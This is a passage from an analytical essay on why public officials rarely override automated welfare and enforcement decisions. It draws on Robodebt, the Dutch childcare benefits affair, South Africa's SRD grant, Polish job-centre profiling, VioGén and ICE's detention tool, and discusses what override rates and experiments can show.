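Australian welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight. From 2015, Robodebt compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the system could spread the annual figure evenly across the year. The Australian tax year starts in July. A student who earned $13,000 between July and December, and claimed benefits while out of work from January to June, would therefore seem to have earned $500 every fortnight. The system could then calculate a debt for months in which she had earned nothing. Petra's software makes a similar mistake when it averages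 the porter's back pay.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet omitted the warning. The scheme also reduced staff's role. Compliance officers had previously sought payroll records from employers, but the scheme left that task to the people who had received benefits. If someone produced payslips, an officer could enter the correct earnings, and the debt might shrink or disappear. Otherwise, the average could stand. The commission called the removal of "the human element" from the early scheme "a key factor in the harm it did", in a passage the Ombudsman quotes.

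An officer did not need discretion or a special override power to reject a debt based only on an average. A person owes a debt only if the agency has overpaid her, and an annual average could not establish that. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was not valid. By then, the scheme had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

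But an officer who refused to raise the debt in 2016 would have had to work this out for herself, without access to the 2014 advice, and defy her instructions. From 2017, some tribunal members set averaged debts aside, but the department neither appealed nor changed its general practice, so their reasoning did little to help people who had not complained. Senior officials knew of serious doubts about the law but left junior staff to apply the calculation as if there were none. Publishing the legal advice would probably have helped those staff more than redrafting the statute.

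### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is better evidence that the state of the law can stop officials from correcting a harsh result. The tax administration's benefits office advanced parents part of the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the office could reclaim the whole year's benefit. For example, a mother who had received €9,000 and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her share might have to repay all €9,000. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and many fell deeply into debt.

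The office believed that the statute required this all-or-nothing approach. The Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for such disputes, agreed for years. On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position, although the relevant wording of the statute had not changed. It held that the office could award a benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had shown, and could weigh the parent's interests before deciding how much to reclaim.

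*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the December 2020 report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the affair, concluded that the law had not compelled the harsh approach, and criticised parliament, the government, the tax administration and the administrative courts. Staff who thought they had no choice were therefore wrong about the statute, at least as the court later read it, but before October 2019 they had good reason to think so. An official who reclaimed only €300 from the mother would have departed from both office policy and the rulings of the highest court.

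It is hard to say whether the law was unclear or clearly forbade a smaller claim. The text supported two readings, but the case law had settled on one, so officials faced a firm rule. Telling them to follow the existing law more carefully would have helped little. It could have helped if the law had expressly allowed proportionate repayment, or if the court had changed its interpretation earlier.

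In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the office, wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow the advice. As in Robodebt, the people deciding individual cases kept applying the old policy even after someone had recognised the problem.

The affair offers less evidence about overriding software. A risk-scoring model helped the office select applications to check, but the office demanded full repayment because of how it interpreted the law. A reviewer who rejected the model's risk score could have spared a parent extra scrutiny. If the reviewer had checked the file anyway and found €300 missing, the all-or-nothing rule would still have applied.

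### South Africa's rule for conflicting checks

South Africa once had an express rule for deciding which of two automated results should prevail, but the minister repealed it after a few months. The rule applied to the Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in 2020 and paid R350 a month to adults with little or no income. The Department of Social Development's *Regulations Relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress* (2022) listed what the social security agency, SASSA, "may use" to verify that an applicant was poor enough: the applicant's declaration, a questionnaire, and checks with government databases and the applicant's bank. If the bank check contradicted the databases, the bank result "must be used to make the final determination".

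The *Joint Submission on Amendments to the Regulations Relating to COVID-19* (2022), by the think tank IEJ and the human rights law organisation SERI, asked the department in July 2022 to state clearly the order in which SASSA performed the checks. Instead, from 1 August, the department removed the rule about conflicts without replacing it. The Department of Social Development's consolidated *Regulations Relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress, 2022* (2022), which include amendments up to April 2025, still contain no replacement.

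| Question | April to July 2022 | From August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What if the bank and database checks disagree? | The bank result decides | No rule |
| What if a check contradicts the applicant's declaration? | No rule | No rule |
| May an applicant submit new evidence on appeal? | No | No |

Suppose a woman's sister sends her R1,000 to buy school uniforms for the sister's children. The woman fails the bank check because the income limit from August 2022 was R624 a month, although none of the money is for her. The original rule did not clearly stop SASSA from accepting her explanation, because it covered only conflicts between the two automated checks. After August, the words "may use" gave the agency a stronger basis for relying on her declaration.

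Yet the bank check was fully automated, so although the law allowed an official to believe her explanation, there was no official to consider it. An appeal tribunal could set aside the refusal, but it could consider only evidence that she had given when she applied, and the online form had not let her upload a letter from her sister. The tribunal might therefore lack the one fact that justified changing the result. This limit on evidence was clear in law, and the state later conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

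According to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*, the agency rejected 2.1 million applications in 2020 because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance database, and it later said that up to 85% of those rejections, almost 1.8 million, may have been wrong. When the 2022 regulations took effect, approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. The bank check contributed to the drop, but the income limit also fell, from R595 to R350, and everyone had to reapply.

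### The High Court ruling and the appeal

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found much of the scheme unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). It struck down the provisions for the online-only application, the ban on new evidence and both automated checks. It also ruled that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments, so the money for the uniforms would not count as income.

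His reasoning on conflicting checks is less satisfactory. He rejected giving priority to the bank result because the bank check was a "blunt instrument" that ignored why someone had received money. But he also objected that letting officials resolve the conflict gave them "unfettered discretion". And he described the bank-first rule as though it were still in force, although it had been deleted more than two years earlier. He made that mistake after hearing from three legal teams, so a SASSA official could hardly have been sure which rule applied.

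The claimants had asked the judge to declare the regulations invalid for failing to explain how to resolve a conflict. His order contains no such declaration, perhaps because he had struck down both checks, so there was no longer a conflict to resolve. His objection to unguided discretion still matters for anyone drafting an override power. A clause that lets officials reject an automated result but gives them no criteria might solve the problem of rigid software, only for a court to strike it down as arbitrary.

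Unclear law probably contributed little to the wrong refusals. Gaffley, a legal scholar, notes that the 2022 regulations often treated automated results as definitive. Money also mattered. The department said it had introduced the bank test to stay within its budget, and Twala concluded that the state persisted with the test to reduce the number of people it had to pay. The National Treasury disputed this, arguing that the checks were there to prevent fraud and mistaken payments, and that no other method was as reliable.

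The state appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyer said that replacing the automated process with one requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The system included about 15 million people, and the agency checked their means every month. That workload is a strong argument against having officials examine every application, but a weaker one against having them examine refusals that applicants dispute. The state accepted this when it agreed to a wider appeal process.

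The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the department cannot finalise a planned income support policy until the court rules.

### How eCAT limits an examiner's reasoning

In all these cases, someone could see that an agency had refused, cancelled or reclaimed a payment. Software can also restrict the reasons an official may give for a decision, which is much harder to detect. Talbert argues that this happens with the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which disability examiners must use when they first decide claims for the US Social Security Administration.

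Federal regulations set out five steps for deciding whether someone is disabled, starting with whether the person is working and sometimes ending with whether they could do another job. eCAT takes the examiner through these steps on a series of screens with required fields, then turns the examiner's answers into a standard document that explains the decision. If the claimant appeals, judges rely on that document as a key part of the record.

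With version 9.0, the agency changed eCAT so that examiners could no longer "inadvertently" use one regulatory provision, Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00, to direct a decision, but it did not amend the regulation. According to Talbert, this kind of change can remove a line of reasoning that the law permits. An examiner may have authority to use that reasoning but cannot enter it in eCAT. It then doesn't appear in the record, and a judge has no reason to ask why it is missing.

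The mechanism is plausible, but Rule 204.00 may be a poor example. The agency's word "inadvertently" suggests that it was preventing a mistake. If examiners were using the rule where it did not apply, eCAT was enforcing the regulation, and examiners lost no lawful option. The rule applies to people who can still do heavy work and generally leads to a refusal of benefits, so blocking it would not obviously harm claimants. Talbert does not identify anyone who lost a claim because of the change or estimate how many decisions it affected.

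Talbert's comparison with the immigration enforcement agency ICE is stronger. ICE officers use a tool when deciding whether to detain someone. ICE stopped the tool from recommending release, and one study estimated that this change cut releases by half. The drop suggests that many officers followed the tool's recommendations, but it does not show whether they doubted their authority to depart from them.

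Neither example depends on unclear law. An examiner could know exactly what the regulation permits and still have nowhere to record her reasoning. A clearer regulation would help mainly by giving claimants' lawyers a text to compare with the screens. The lawyers would also need to see the screens. Talbert recommends that agencies disclose the design features that structure decisions and consider consulting the public before making major changes to them.

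### What case reports can establish

An investigation can trace how a particular failure happened. The emails of April 2021 are good evidence that Services Australia asked about the change from "must" to "may" and then accepted DEWR's answer. A survey of officials probably would not have uncovered that exchange. A single well-documented case can also disprove a general claim, as the Targeted Compliance Framework does for the claim that officials will use a discretion whenever the statute clearly gives them one.

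Case reports cannot show how often unclear authority stops officials from overriding automated decisions, because inquiries usually begin after serious harm or persistent complaints. If Petra quietly corrected the porter's refusal, no royal commission would examine her office, even if the law there were just as unclear. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need to sample systems regardless of whether they had failed, and include offices where officials doubted their authority but overrode results anyway.

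Inquiries also miss failures that nobody notices. The unlawful cancellations in Australia continued for about 17 months before outside lawyers happened to find the problem, and the agencies' own checks might never have caught it. The published cases could therefore make systems in general look worse than they are while still leaving out many errors. Counting how many of these cases involved unclear law would not show what share of all failures involved it.

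Officials' explanations of their own motives need particular care. An official who followed a harmful result has reason to tell an inquiry that the law left her no choice, since she may otherwise have to admit that she was rushed or did not look closely. Judges and ombudsmen are asked whether agencies acted lawfully and reasonably, so they are more likely to find a defective legal basis than to measure how much staff trusted the software. Documents written before the harm became public are better evidence. The most useful would be notes in which officials said they thought a result was wrong and asked whether they could change it. The published findings on the Targeted Compliance Framework include questions of this kind between departments, but none from an official deciding an individual case.

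## How often officials override, and what the rate can tell us

Agencies' override rates show how often officials depart from software in routine cases, which inquiries into failures cannot show. The published rates for decision support tools are low, even where staff were formally free to change the result. Staff changed fewer than 4% of results in Polish job centres, about 5% in Spanish domestic violence cases, and about 3.5% of recommendations to detain people in the United States immigration system. These figures are several years old, and Poland has since abandoned its tool. Low rates could mean that officials feel unable to act on their doubts, but several other explanations fit equally well.

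### Poland's job centres

The Polish algorithm that sorted unemployed people between 2014 and 2019 gave each person one of three profiles. Profile I offered help with finding a job, plus a few other services if an adviser could justify them. Profile II offered the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, but people in it who did not cooperate could lose all their entitlements. People in profile III did not have to look for work, but had no right to join the regular programmes.

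The law gave advisers discretion. The statute specified only that the help should be "appropriate" to the person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors, such as how committed someone was to looking for work, but assigned them no weights. Courts later read these rules as calling for a case-by-case assessment.

The software was much more rigid. It used 24 questions, filling in eight answers from existing records, and the adviser entered the other 16 during an interview. It scored each answer from 0 to 8, added the scores into two totals (distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it), multiplied the totals by fixed coefficients and compared the results with cut-off values. The adviser could then accept the resulting profile without justifying it, or choose a different one, which she had to justify in writing.

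Advisers rarely overrode the automated result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reported early statistics showing that staff overrode just under one result in a hundred, and gave lack of time and fear of supervisors as reasons. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, put the share of corrected profiles at below 4%. The two figures are compatible and may cover different periods.

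Researchers found that some advisers changed the answers to get a different profile, and neither figure includes these cases. A 2018 article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG notes that one question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. An adviser who thought a single mother belonged in profile II could try a different answer. The records would show that the adviser agreed with the software, whether the change was an honest correction or a concealed override.

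Advisers accepted nearly every result from a system that many of their offices disliked. AlgorithmWatch reported that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These answers make it hard to believe that advisers overrode so rarely simply because the results were right, although staff can dislike a system and still agree with its result in a particular case.

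In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because the minister's regulation, rather than a statute, specified what data the tool could use. The government withdrew it the following year. The tribunal's objection did not concern whether advisers could override the results, so the ruling is little help in judging how clear their authority was.

### Rates that count overrides in one direction

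Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The result determines how they protect her, from occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers may raise the score if they see a greater risk, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

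The government's security secretariat first set the system's rules in a 2007 instruction, and later instructions have amended them, so the 2014 rate may not describe current practice. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit begun in 2021, gives the same 95%, possibly because it repeats the earlier finding. Better figures would have to come from the government. In 2024 The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén worked and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

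If officers can only raise a score, the 5% covers only cases where they thought the software had underestimated the danger. It does not show how often they thought a score was too high.

The American figure, from ICE's immigration detention tool, also covers overrides in only one direction. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a June 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the tool recommended detaining 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or about 3.5%.

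Unclear rules do not always make officials defer to software. ICE officers had no formal policy on when to use the tool or how to explain a departure from it, and many did not run it at all. Officers in San Antonio understood that everyone in custody needed an assessment, while officers in Houston said each field office had the authority to "do things their way". Houston completed only 31% of its required assessments in 2023.

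Across the two years, ICE detained 209,227 people without an assessment, nearly 18 times as many as it released against the tool's recommendation. An override rate leaves out these cases because there was no result to replace. The unclear rules seem to have given Houston's officers more freedom to ignore the tool, though they did not use that freedom to release the people in this group. The rules were mainly unclear about whether officers had to use the tool at all, rather than whether they could reject its result.

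The inspector general recommended a formal policy and an office to oversee the process. The policy recommendation is now closed, but the office recommendation is still listed as open.

### How four different offices can have the same rate

A simple formula shows why these rates are hard to interpret:

Override rate = e·d·a + (1 − e)·f

Here e is the share of the software's results that are wrong, d is the chance that an official notices a wrong result, and a is the chance that she replaces it once she has noticed it. The first part of the formula is therefore the share of all results that officials rightly replace. In the second part, f is the share of correct results that officials replace.

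Suppose one office of Petra's benefits agency decides 1,000 claims, and the software gets 8% of them wrong. Officials notice half of the 80 errors, but feel so unsure of their legal authority that they correct only five of those 40, an override rate of 0.5%. At another office, the software gets only 1% of 1,000 claims wrong. Officials there notice half of the ten errors and correct all five, so their override rate is also 0.5%.

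The same rate can arise in at least two other ways. Officials may be willing to act but notice only five of 80 errors, or they may miss every error and replace five correct results.

| What happens at the office | Wrong results | Errors noticed | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials notice errors but rarely act | 80 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 75 |
| Officials rarely notice errors | 80 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 75 |
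| The software is usually right | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Officials replace correct results | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

All four offices would report an override rate of 0.5%, although the first two leave 15 times as many claimants with wrong results as the third. Clearer law could help only the first office, and only if doubt about the law stopped its officials from overriding. Lack of time or a manager who discouraged overrides might equally have stopped them. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish tool, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how front-line staff oversaw it. Any of these could lower a, and some could also lower d.

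The Spanish rate is just as ambiguous. If officers noticed half of the scores that were too low, raised all of those, and never raised a score by mistake, a 5% rate would mean VioGén underestimated the risk in 10% of cases. If they raised only a quarter of the low scores they noticed, the same rate would mean 40%.

### What a low rate can still prove

An override rate puts an upper limit on how many errors officials have corrected by overriding. If they replace 0.5% of results, they have corrected at most five errors in every 1,000 cases this way. A separate estimate of how often the software is wrong makes it possible to calculate the smallest number of errors that remained, apart from any that staff fixed by changing the inputs.

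Poland's labour ministry unintentionally provided data for such an estimate. Its internal papers show that it had tuned the formula to put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It did no statistical analysis of what each group needed. In 2015 it adjusted the formula to produce shares of 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people.

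Suppose each person had one profile that best suited their needs. Anyone the old and new formulas placed differently then got the wrong profile from at least one of them. The two formulas' error rates must therefore add up to more than 10%, so at least one formula was wrong more than 5% of the time. If advisers changed fewer than 4% of that formula's results, they left some errors in place, even if every change they made was right. If they changed fewer than 1%, more than 4% of people kept a wrong profile unless an adviser had adjusted their answers.

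This calculation is weak because it assumes that each person had only one right profile. The law left the boundaries between profiles unclear, so an adviser might lawfully have put a borderline case in either of two. Some of the people the new formula moved may have had an acceptable profile both times. But this is unlikely to explain every move, since the ministry changed the cut-offs to reach its target shares, not because it had learned anything new about people's needs.

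### The cost of giving reasons

The Polish rule on justifications could discourage overrides even if every adviser knew she had the authority to make them, because a supervisor might read her justification.

In a statement quoted by the ICO, the British Home Office said that staff can accept or reject each recommendation from its IPIC tool, which recommends immigration cases for them to consider next, and that it sets no targets for either. However, a lawyer quoted by Privacy International, a campaign group that complained to the ICO about the tool, said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. A file without reasons does not show whether the official examined the recommendation or simply clicked "accept", and a published acceptance rate would not show this either.

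Requiring reasons for an override can also prevent mistakes, because an official who has to explain herself may realise that the software was right. Suppose again that 80 of 1,000 results are wrong and officials notice 40. Without a duty to give reasons, they correct 20 of those but also replace nine correct results. With the duty, they correct ten and replace one correct result. The override rate falls from 2.9% to 1.1%, but the number of wrong results left rises only from 69 to 71. A manager who saw only the rate might conclude that the rule had badly weakened human review.

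Asking officials to explain why they accept some results, not just why they override others, would help to show whether they are paying attention. An agency could require a short explanation in a random sample of the cases they accept. This would take less time than explaining every decision, and agreeing would take slightly more effort than it does now.

ICE expects officers to give reasons for overriding its tool but does not define what counts as a sufficient reason. The inspector general checked a statistical sample of 266 releases that went against the tool's recommendation and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them, or 71%. If the sample is representative, officers both overrode the tool and recorded adequate reasons in only about 1% of the cases where it recommended detention. The poorly justified releases may still have been right, but a reviewer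 cannot distinguish a sound decision that was badly documented from a careless one.

### Who gains and who loses

Overrides do not always help the people whom the software treats worst. In Spain, a woman may get closer protection if an officer raises her risk score. But according to the Eticas auditors' findings on the AI Incident Database, officers raise scores even less often when they feel overworked. A woman in danger may therefore get less protection if she reports the violence when officers are busy.

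The auditors also warned that if officers lack clear instructions on when and how to intervene, women may receive different scores depending on who files their case. This is a reason for clearer rules even if officers are not afraid to override. One officer might raise a score because of a threat that her colleague would ignore, and both might feel confident that they were allowed to do so. Eticas found that only 35% of women knew their score, so most could not have asked an officer to reconsider it, though the auditors acknowledged that their sample was not representative.

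In Poland, single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely than others to be placed in profile III, which restricted their access to help. According to HIIG, a third of all unemployed people were in that profile, more than the 15% or 20% that the ministry had aimed for. If an adviser had moved a disabled man from profile III to profile II, he could have applied for training, but he would also have faced penalties if he failed to cooperate, so he might not have wanted the change.

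She could not have guaranteed him a place either. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in any of these programmes. Unless the job centre had spare places, giving him one meant someone else would miss out. An overall rate of 1% or 4% does not show whether advisers used their overrides to help groups the algorithm disadvantaged or to favour people who argued their case well.

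The inspector general's main concern about the 11,754 people whom ICE released against the tool's recommendation was the possible harm to others. The tool had classified 11,608 of them as a high flight risk and 328 as a high risk to public safety, with some people in both groups. These predictions do not show how many people later disappeared or committed a crime. The review looked only for people whom ICE might have been wrong to release. It did not count those whom officers kept in detention despite having good reason to release them, and they are the people whom deference to the tool would harm.

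### Records that could separate the explanations

The most useful addition to an agency's records would be a way for officials to log disagreement with a result without having to change it. At the first of the four offices in the table, officials would log 40 disagreements and make five overrides. At the other three, they would log five disagreements and override all five results.

The agency would also need to re-examine some of the results that officials left unchanged, as well as the ones they replaced. If each office had decided 1,000 claims and reviewers checked 200 of the unchanged results at random, they could expect roughly these findings:

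| What happens at the office | Disagreements logged | Errors found in 200 unchanged results | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials notice errors but rarely act | 40 | 15 | 5 of 5 |
| Officials rarely notice errors | 5 | 15 | 5 of 5 |
| The software is usually right | 5 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Officials replace correct results | 5 | 2 | 0 of 5 |

The log would not show why officials at the first office did not override, so they should also record a reason. The form would need separate options for "I am not sure whether the law allows this", "the law forbids this", lack of time, a manager's instruction and a locked field. Otherwise, an agency might spend a year clarifying a statute when the actual obstacle was a locked field.

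Officials may be reluctant to fill in such a log honestly. If Petra records that the porter's refusal looks wrong and then lets it stand, she has created evidence against herself. Anonymous entries would reduce this problem but make it harder to check whether she was right. An agency could instead promise not to use the log in disciplinary cases, but this would work only if staff believed the promise.

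Announcing that officials may override decisions would provide another test. If doubt about the law is holding them back, overrides should increase at the first office. If officials there went from acting on one in eight of the errors they notice to one in two, the override rate would rise from 0.5% to 2%. The announcement should have little effect at offices where officials rarely notice errors or where the software is usually right.

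The test works only if the agency changes nothing else at the same time, which rules out Australia's aged care records. Comparing Polish override rates before and after 2015 would have a similar problem, because the ministry changed the formula and so probably the number of errors. An agency could avoid this by telling some offices about the clarified power a few months before others and comparing the two groups.

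Appeals can show whether officials' unspoken doubts were justified. If tribunals reversed 40% of the refusals that officials had privately marked as doubtful, but only 10% of the rest, the officials would evidently have been spotting real errors and letting them stand. Researchers would have to exclude reversals that relied on new evidence, such as a payslip that the official never received. They would also miss people who did not appeal. The Australian employment department's review of its unlawful cancellations avoided that gap because it did not wait for people to challenge them.

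Errors are harder to identify when a tool predicts what someone will do. Nobody can observe whether someone ICE detained would have absconded if released. In Spain, a successful override can look like a mistake. If an officer raises a woman's risk score and the extra protection prevents an attack, the records will show a woman rated high risk who came to no harm.

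## What experiments and interviews show about why officials defer

An agency's records may show that officials left wrong results in place, but they seldom show why. Experimenters can investigate the reasons by giving similar people the same cases and changing one thing at a time, such as whether advice comes from software or a human. Interviewers can ask staff directly, although staff may not know their own reasons or may prefer to give flattering ones. The experiments so far give little support to the idea that officials trust software blindly. They provide almost no evidence about the effect of legal doubt, because none of those described below varied what the law allowed.

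### Tests of blind trust in software

Automation bias is hard to test because following advice is often sensible. In three Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If participants had a special trust in software, they would have followed the algorithm's prediction more often than the expert's, but they did not do so in any of the three studies.

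The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third study, published with the others in 2023, repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The result may also differ because civil servants answer differently from the earlier participants.

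Because these results compare deference to a computer with deference to a human expert, they cannot rule out a general tendency to defer to both. Someone who accepts whatever she is given, whether by a computer or a colleague, would show no automation bias on this test but would still leave the same errors in place.

Dutch police officers were selective in another way. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where or how to police. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuitive judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. These officers were agreeing with the software, not deferring to it. But if an officer and the software make the same mistake, nobody corrects it, and the override rate is low for reasons unrelated to the law.

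### Professionals who ignored good advice

People can also reject advice they should follow. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested for both mistakes at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, and to play a game in which players could keep or return borrowed money. The researchers then trained software to predict who had done well.

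Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The recruiters earned more if their hire had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. One group chose without software. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

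Participants made little use of either model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. Despite the warning, they followed the generic model as often as the fair one.

The grades still changed who was successful. Without software, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

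These professionals departed from the software far more often than the Polish job advisers, who changed fewer than 4% of results. One likely reason is that the Polish advisers had to write a justification to change a result, whereas the professionals in the experiment could choose either applicant with one click. The professionals also had no statute, manager or queue of claimants to think about.

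Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for follow-up interviews about their work. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. People from the same pool had overridden freely in a game, which suggests that having an employer might matter a great deal. Thirteen volunteers from private firms cannot establish how officials behave, but the contrast gives reason to doubt that experiments without an employer can explain deference inside an agency.

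### Experiments with serving officials

Software can also weaken an official's confidence in her own view. Petersen's *Decision-Support Systems at the Frontline* reports a survey experiment with 772 caseworkers in 39 Danish unemployment agencies. Input from a decision support system changed how caseworkers assessed clients and how they said they would treat them, and the effect depended on whether the case was simple or complex. In most cases the input also made caseworkers less certain of their own assessments, even when it agreed with them. An official in that position may let a result stand because she no longer trusts her objection to it, and telling her that the law permits an override would not restore her confidence.

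Less certainty does not necessarily make decisions worse. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which child protection workers in the United States decided which cases to investigate, some with an algorithm's risk predictions and some without. Workers who saw the predictions did not follow them mechanically, but they shifted investigations towards children more likely to come to harm. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency placed fewer Black children under surveillance. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to other information in the file.

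Grimon and Mills also estimated how the algorithm would have performed alone, and found that workers and the algorithm together would do better than full automation in both efficiency and equity. They calculated this result rather than running a trial in which software decided alone.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of similar discussions and found that workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A worker who ignores a mid-range score and happens to reach the same conclusion has neither deferred to the software nor overridden it.

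### Predictions that supervisors can see

The best experimental evidence on blame comes from job centres in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, where software predicted how long each newly registered job seeker would be out of work. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers between October 2013 and February 2014. Caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases, and recorded their own estimate before seeing it.

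The canton wanted caseworkers to give early help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers learned from the predictions but put more effort into people who were expected to find work quickly. They were significantly more likely to schedule a second meeting with these job seekers within a month, and these job seekers left unemployment sooner. Their wages in the new jobs did not change.

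Arni and Körtner explain this as a way of avoiding blame. Suppose the software predicts that one job seeker will be out of work for 90 days and another for 300. If the first is still out of work after 120 days, a supervisor who can see the prediction may ask what the caseworker did wrong. If the second is out of work for 300 days, the caseworker can use the prediction as an excuse. A caseworker who wants to avoid awkward questions will therefore spend her time on the first job seeker.

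Two findings support this account. The effect was largest where the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment, so that beating the prediction seemed achievable. When caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not work harder for people they expected to find jobs quickly, so a preference for easy cases cannot explain the result. Supervision was also a normal part of the job. In an earlier survey of Swiss caseworkers, 23% had written targets linked to their office's performance index, and another 57% had supervisors who discussed performance with them without setting formal targets.

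But the experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions, so blame is an inferred explanation that fits the pattern. A trial that hid the predictions from some supervisors would test that explanation directly.

The Swiss software also gave forecasts, so caseworkers had no recommendation to reject. Arni and Körtner contrast their findings with a 2023 study by Albright, in which judges deciding on bail followed an algorithm's recommendations because doing so shielded them from blame if a defendant reoffended. A forecast instead exposes an official to criticism. Petra's position is more like the judges', because her software returns a refusal.

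### What staff say about their work

Field researchers have spent the most time with child welfare workers. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues studied a child welfare agency in the midwestern United States for eight months, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. Staff used four algorithms for tasks such as judging whether a foster placement would last and whether a child was at risk of sex trafficking. The researchers found that relying too heavily on algorithms to serve the agency's procedures could damage workers' discretion, but that an algorithm could support that discretion if the procedures fully supported the algorithm.

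Their framework groups laws and policies with resources and training under "bureaucratic processes". A caseworker probably experiences them together, since the statute, the budget and the gaps in her training all limit her at once. But the grouping makes it difficult to tell which of them led her to accept a score.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), which draws on two years of observation at a child welfare agency, shows time pressure more clearly. Caseworkers who were short of time and under pressure from the organisation had to do what the researchers call repair work, restoring procedures and decisions that the algorithms had disrupted. They did not passively accept what the software produced, but time spent repairing one case leaves less time for questioning the result in another.

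Saxena and Guha also review research on a screening tool used by a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff had little information about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable, and made a collaborative game of figuring it out. They overrode some of its mistakes, which reduced the racial bias in its results. Poor information did not make these workers defer. Child welfare is unusual, however, because the public criticises agencies both for taking children from their parents and for leaving them in danger, so following the software offers only partial protection from blame, whatever it recommends.

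Trust may also grow with use, which a single experimental session would miss. In the commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola, who researches human judgement, describes his own experiments in which software that gave direct answers led people to rely on it more over time. When it later gave wrong guidance, they missed even obvious errors. Spatola argues that tight deadlines, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make reliance a rational response to the job. He wants agencies to test whether staff still notice errors after repeated exposure. That seems a better check than a quiz on training day, when the tool is new and staff are alert.

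Unclear rules appear in a few of these accounts, though not as a reason for deferring. Polish officials began profiling unemployed people partly to standardise how job centres selected them for help. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, staff needed a great deal of discretion to use the tool and had to improvise, while its operating rules remained secret. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override. A clause stating that they were allowed to override would not have helped them judge when an override was wise.

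### How well the evidence supports each explanation

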